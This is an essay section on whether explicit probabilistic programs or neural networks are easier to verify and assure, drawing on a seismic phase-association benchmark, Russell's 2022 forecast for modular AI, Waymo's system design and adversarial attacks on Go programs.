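### Where the program's advantage runs out

Network verifiers are much better than the tools for open-universe programs at proving claims about a whole region of inputs. α,β-CROWN handles networks with millions of parameters, whereas the guaranteed bounds for probabilistic programs become impractical after a handful of continuous choices. To prove that the radar tool refuses a descent for every set of blips within 1 km of a given set, an assessor would have to bound the output of an entire inference engine, which is much harder than bounding a single pass through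 a network.

A learned component, such as a neural network inside a Pyro program, also limits what people can check by reading the program. Reading the crossing program does not show whether its detector's miss rate stays at 0.1 at dusk.

Even when a program's assumptions are short, a complete run can be too large for any person to follow. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, reports that the nuclear test monitoring system began as a probabilistic program that took a few minutes to write, and that it may build internal representations with hundreds of thousands of random variables while running.

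A machine-written model may be too long for a person to review in full. At one line a minute, reading 100,000 lines would take 42 working weeks, and the reviewer would still have to think about how the lines interact. But the reviewer can quickly list every statement that mentions pedestrians, whereas searching a list of weights for "pedestrian" would find nothing. The automatic dependency checks also work on the whole program, though these steps give less than a full understanding of it.

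### One task, five methods

Few studies compare model-based and neural methods on the same open-universe problem. *Benchmarking seismic phase associators* (Puente Huerta, Sippl and colleagues, 2025) compares them on phase association, the task of grouping detections, called *picks*, into events. NET-VISA also performs this task, but it was not among the five programs tested. The study used artificial data so that the right answer was known.

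They placed random earthquakes under real station networks in California and northern Chile, calculated the arrival times, added errors, deleted some stations and mixed in false picks. An earthquake counted as found if a program's event contained at least half of its picks. *Recall* is the share of real earthquakes found, and *precision* is the share of reported earthquakes that are real. The Chilean results range from 100 earthquakes a day with few false picks to 2,000 a day with three false picks for every true one:

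| Program | Method | Easiest case | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyOcto | Searches space and time using a travel-time model | Above 0.97 | Just under 0.8 |
| GENIE | Neural network on a graph of stations and possible sources | Above 0.97 | Just under 0.8 |
| REAL | Searches a grid using a travel-time model | Above 0.97 | 0.54 |
| GaMMA | Fits a probability distribution with one component per earthquake | About 0.9 | Ran out of memory |
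| PhaseLink | Recurrent neural network that reads picks in order | About 0.87 | Near zero |

An explicit model and a neural network tied for first place, so the choice between them did not decide the result. Using a probabilistic model did not help by itself either. GaMMA, the closest of the five to an open-universe program, used up 200 gigabytes of memory.

The tests in which conditions changed are more informative. When Puente Huerta and colleagues raised the errors in arrival times to 10–15% of the travel time, PyOcto's recall fell below 0.25. PyOcto has a named setting for how far a pick may be from its predicted time. Changing that setting brought recall back to about 0.85 but let more false picks into the events. A readable assumption makes this kind of repair possible, but someone has to notice that the assumption is wrong. GENIE kept a combined score for precision and recall above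 0.75 without any adjustment.

Both programs also had a western limit to their search area and missed most earthquakes beyond it. Fixing this required changing the limit in PyOcto and retraining GENIE.

When the researchers cut the Californian seismic network from 91 stations to 21, GENIE's score stayed above 0.9, but PhaseLink's fell from about 0.9 to 0.4 unless they retrained it. GENIE has a declared node for each station and each possible source location, while PhaseLink reads a plain sequence of picks. Two neural networks are too few to prove that the declared nodes made the difference, although Puente Huerta and colleagues also credit GENIE's graph structure.

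GENIE's training data came from a simulator that places earthquakes, computes arrival times and adds false picks. An assessor can therefore read GENIE's assumptions in the simulator, though not in the network's weights, and could object to the rate of false picks as easily as to a line of BLOG. Simulation-based tests would then have to show that the network learned what the simulator implies.

The tie for first place needs some caution. The developers of PyOcto and GENIE co-authored the benchmark, and its artificial data partly follow the recipe used to train GENIE. The researchers also tuned PyOcto, REAL and GaMMA on the nine main test runs but could tune the neural methods only minimally.

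### Russell's forecast and the record

In his 2022 essay, Russell predicted that in the coming decade the pendulum would probably swing away from end-to-end deep learning. It would swing back towards systems with modular parts of well-defined meaning, built on logic and probability theory. Deep learning would connect these systems to raw perception. He acknowledged that many people disagreed, and he gave six reasons:

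- Deep learning often generalises badly and needs too much data.
- Such problems might sink flagship projects like self-driving cars.
- One can analyse a modular system as having knowledge and reasoning with it, which makes it more rigorous and transparent.
- Circuits, including neural networks, are poor at expressing general knowledge.
- A learner needs prior knowledge to generalise reliably from a few examples.
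- It is far better to improve a system by giving it knowledge than by giving it more training data.

By December 2026, nearly half of the decade had passed and the swing had not happened. The leading general-purpose systems were still large trained networks. In the same essay, Russell had called the hope of reaching general-purpose AI through more data and computing power "overly optimistic", and the language understanding of that time "often parrot-like". Much has changed since then, as the verification competition results show. Two people used Anthropic's Claude Code to create Vibecheck over two months, and it placed second, close behind α,β-CROWN, with no penalties.

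Some of Russell's reasons have held up better than others. Users now give language models knowledge in plain text, so this is no longer a special benefit of logic and probability. A language model can also get around the limits of circuits by writing a program and running it. This brings back symbolic code, but the network uses the program as a tool, which is the reverse of what Russell described. His argument from transparency has weakened the least, because people can still explain or verify so little of a language model.

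Waymo, Russell's example of the modular approach, now carries passengers without a driver in several US cities. In December 2025, Waymo described its system as a foundation model, a large network for many tasks, whose parts exchange learned representations and which engineers can train end to end. The system also produces explicit objects, their attributes and a map of the road, and a separate layer checks each planned path. Waymo has thus kept explicit objects, partly for validation, but has moved towards the end-to-end training that Russell expected to decline.

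Even his own fellowship has produced little on probabilistic programs beyond SMCP3. Another paper that Schmidt Sciences lists is about understanding trained networks, and finds evidence that a chess-playing neural network had learned to look ahead. The list ends in 2024 and may be incomplete.

Defenders can point out that the forecast runs until 2032. They can also argue that assurance is a different test from capability, because it concerns how badly a system could do rather than how well it usually does. Russell's group showed the difference with Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. Under the standard rating formula, that player should win about one game in 300 against them. Yet an average player could beat the programs with an unusual but legal style of play.

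The Go example shows that a highly capable program can have serious hidden weaknesses, but it doesn't show that an explicit program of similar strength would avoid them. Russell describes AlphaGo as a traditional tree-search program that uses neural networks to choose branches and evaluate positions. KataGo, the main program his group defeated, has the same basic design, and its explicit search did not protect it from errors in the learned parts.

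Another reply is that people need not build modular systems by hand. Russell compares these systems to science, whose concepts have clear meanings even though people ultimately learned them from data. Machine-written probabilistic programs would be a step in this direction and could remove much of the labour that has kept explicit models small. McDermott's warning about names would still apply to every learned variable, so engineers would have to test each one, much as interpretability researchers now test the labels they give to a network's features.
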